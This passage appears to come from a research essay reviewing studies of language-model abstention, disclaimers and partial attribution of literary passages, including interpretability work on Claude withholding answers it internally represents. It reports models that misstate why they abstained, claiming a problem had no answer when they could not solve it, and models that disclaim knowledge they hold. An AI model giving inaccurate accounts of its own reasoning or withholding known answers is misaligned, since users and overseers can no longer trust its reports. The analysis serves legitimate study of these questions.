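The assumption of unchanged choices is not exactly true. In the second round, GPT-4o's first choice was still the most probable of the four real options in 82% of the trials. But even in the worst case, the figure of 60% would fall only to 36%, which is above chance. GPT-4o answered 43.4% of the questions in the second round. If it had got all of these right when forced to answer, its remaining right answers, which cover 20.3% of all the questions, must have come from questions it later declined, and they would make up 36% of those.

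The more serious problem is that 25% may be too low a baseline. Each question had one wrong option similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. In the question about who received the Rosenblatt Award, for instance, "Golden Gate" isn't even a person. Suppose GPT-4o knew the answer to a share k of the declined questions and guessed among n plausible options on the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ n

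An accuracy of 60% implies that GPT-4o knew about 46% of the answers if all four options seemed plausible to it, but only about 20% if it could always rule out two of them. Ruling out options is a form of partial knowledge, like knowing that a poem is Imagist without knowing who wrote it.

Recognizing the right answer among the options is also easier than recalling it. By the equivalent estimate, only about 9% of the answers GPT-5-mini withheld on open SimpleQA questions were right. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that much of GPT-4o's 60% came from seeing the options. GPT-4o may also have declined some questions because the prompt warned that some might have no right option.

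### Removing the option to reply "Unknown"

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems, each with some premises and a conclusion to label true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but when "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average. The researchers reran the declined problems without that option, and the models got about 66% of them right.

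Guessing would get 50% of these problems right, so a model would reach 66% accuracy by solving about a third of them and guessing on the rest. The models got 79% of all the problems right when "Unknown" wasn't available, so the ones they declined were harder than average. Their abstention therefore partly tracked their ability to solve a problem, though they also declined many they could solve.

Ling and colleagues argue that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. Part of their evidence is that models chose an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean", almost as often as "Unknown". In one case, the model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. This seems to be weak evidence that models are repeating a stock phrase, because changing the wording of a memorised phrase should make them less likely to choose it. A model with some internal estimate of its doubt could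 express it through any spare option. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often on problems where it was the right answer.

The models' written reasoning comes closer to partial attribution, because an answer and a disclaimer can appear in the same output. Ling and colleagues used a separate language model to extract the conclusion from each piece of reasoning. In the cases where a model chose "Unknown" as its final answer, the extracted conclusion was the right label 40.6% of the time and a wrong label 37.4% of the time. If the remaining cases reached no definite label, the reasoning that did reach one was right only about half the time, as expected by chance. The extraction was also unreliable, failing to recover the right label for 34% of the problems even when "Unknown" wasn't an option.

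The reason a model gives for its disclaimer can also be wrong. When Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the problem had no answer, the models gave the second reason at least 94.6% of the time. Similarly, a model that describes a passage as impossible to attribute may be unable to recall its source.

These were logic problems, which require little memory. The extra option had little effect on four-option questions, including medical and general exam questions that do require factual knowledge. The study therefore can't show how often a model disclaims a source it remembers.

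### Replies that disclaim and then answer

In Moon's data, some replies contain both a disclaimer and an answer. With a stated threshold of 75%, 623 of OLMo 3's 1,000 replies had a phrase such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence. A second model, which graded the content of each reply, counted 64 of these (about 10%) as attempts to answer. With a threshold of 60%, it counted 77 of 686 such replies (about 11%) as attempts.

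Such replies were rare outside the OLMo 3 family, mostly because the other models seldom opened with a disclaimer. The grading model was not perfect, but it seems reliable enough to show that these replies exist. Moon checked 60 replies, drawn from all 12 models, for which the grading model and a simple rule based on phrases and matching answers gave different labels. The grading model's label matched the final human-reviewed label in 87% of these cases, and the simple rule's label matched in 10%.

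Moon doesn't report how many of the 64 answers were right, which is the most useful figure for choosing between the explanations. If a disclaimer marks a claim that is unlikely to be right, answers that follow one should be right less often than answers without one. If it is only a stock phrase, the two groups should be about equally accurate on equally difficult questions.

OLMo 3 also gave 143 replies that didn't open with a disclaimer but still failed to answer the question, according to the grading model. About a quarter of them had reached the length limit. Some may have contained correct background without the requested name, as in the Imagism example, but Moon didn't separate these from the rest. When OLMo 3 had to answer the same 143 questions, it was right 18% of the time, compared with roughly a third of the time on the 500 trivia questions described earlier. This low accuracy suggests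 that the model tended to avoid answering where its memory was weak.

Many studies can't detect partial attribution because they put each reply into a single category. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that instructs a grading model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a reply is an abstention. Expressions of high uncertainty count as abstention. The reply "I'm not sure at all, but it might be Amy Lowell" would probably count too, so nobody would check whether the name was right. A grading model that looks for an attempted answer, as Moon's does, might count the same reply as right or wrong.

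To test whether models apply a threshold to each claim, researchers would need to score each claim separately. Liu and Cohan came fairly close by scoring single sentences, and they found that hedged and unhedged sentences differed in roughly the way they would if models applied such a threshold. But they measured agreement between repeated replies, so their results don't show whether the unhedged claims were more often true.

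Word order may also matter. A model that opens with "I can't identify this poem" hasn't yet written a name it could check. If it then writes the name, the disclaimer is already in the reply. Moon's measurements give this idea only limited support. Before models answered a question, he asked them whether they knew the answer. Separately, he asked them whether their finished answer was true. In the released OLMo 3, the judgement of the finished answer was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.71. Across all 12 models, however, the averages were 0.75 and 0.73, and in the three OLMo 2 models the earlier judgement was better.

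### When a model withholds an answer it knows

Even when a model refuses outright, its internal activity can still contain the right answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they present the work as preliminary. Claude correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user intended harm, Claude's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

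Claude has a feature that is normally more active on the correct option, and this was still true in 93% of the cases with a harmful statement. But the attention heads that usually carry the correct option forward to the output no longer attended to it reliably. Goel and colleagues traced this mainly to a single refusal feature, and accuracy rose to 93% when they turned that feature down. We would expect accuracy near 50% if the refusal feature disrupted the choice between the options, since a model that consistently picked the wrong option would score close to zero.

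So a model can represent which answer is right and still fail to give it. But Claude refused here in response to harm, not doubt, and both options were in the prompt, so it didn't have to recall either one. The researchers also used questions that Claude could always answer. A model that disclaims knowledge of a poem may have no comparable signal for the right author.

The direction for unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 promotes refusal and also reduces attention to the name. If doubt works in a similar way, that would count somewhat against the idea that a disclaimer leaves recall untouched. The rest of the reply would then contain what the model could still recall, perhaps a decade or a school more often than a name.

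Some disclaimers may have little to do with memory or doubt. Goel and colleagues found signs that the same refusal feature is involved when Claude recommends a doctor to a user who lists symptoms. A model that declines to identify a passage could also be following a rule about copyright, like the models in ConfidenceBench that refused to quote from books.

### Remembering a passage or recognising its style

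A model may name a passage's author correctly without remembering the passage. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) notes that the model may have memorised both the text and its author, or it may match the text to a profile of the author's style. The researchers asked the base versions of two models, one of them Llama 3 8B, who wrote each excerpt in a large set. They assumed that the models were unlikely to have a stylistic profile of every author, so they took a high proportion of correct names as a sign that a model had memorised the texts.

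That assumption is reasonable for a small base model but weaker for a large assistant trained on most of Amy Lowell's work and many descriptions of her style. The prompt also stated that the passage was in the model's training data, which discourages the model from disclaiming knowledge of it. In a version of the model with further training, success at naming authors did not correlate significantly with the length of their Wikipedia pages, a rough measure of their fame. If the model relied mainly on memorised passages by famous writers, some correlation would be likely. But the further training may have taught it the authors' styles, so this result is weak evidence about how an ordinary assistant identifies authors.

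*OWL* (2025) tests whether models recall works of world literature in different languages. One of its prompts provides a passage and asks for the title and author, requiring a guess even if the model is uncertain. The reply format allows only a title and a name, so the model can't add a disclaimer. Another prompt hides a proper name in the passage and asks the model to fill it in. This helps separate memory of the text from recognition of its style, because a model may recognise a novelist's prose and name her correctly, but it usually can't infer a minor character's name from the prose alone.

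People can also know part of an answer that they can't produce. In 1966, the psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill read people definitions of uncommon words to induce tip-of-the-tongue states, in which a person feels close to recalling a word. The participants could often give the word's first letter or number of syllables. A model that gives only a poem's decade and school also shows partial recall, but the similarity is limited. The participants recalled details of the word's form, whereas the model gives details of the poem's background. And a person in this state usually feels that they know the word, while the model's disclaimer suggests the opposite.

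None of these experiments directly shows which explanation of partial attribution is right. To find out, researchers could first let a model reply freely to passages it remembers to different degrees, and score the author, decade and school as separate claims. They could then make the model guess the author whenever it had disclaimed knowledge, and ask it to fill in names hidden from the same passages. If it could identify the author but not the hidden names, that would suggest it recognized the style. If it could supply both, it probably had a memory of the text that its disclaimer did not reflect.
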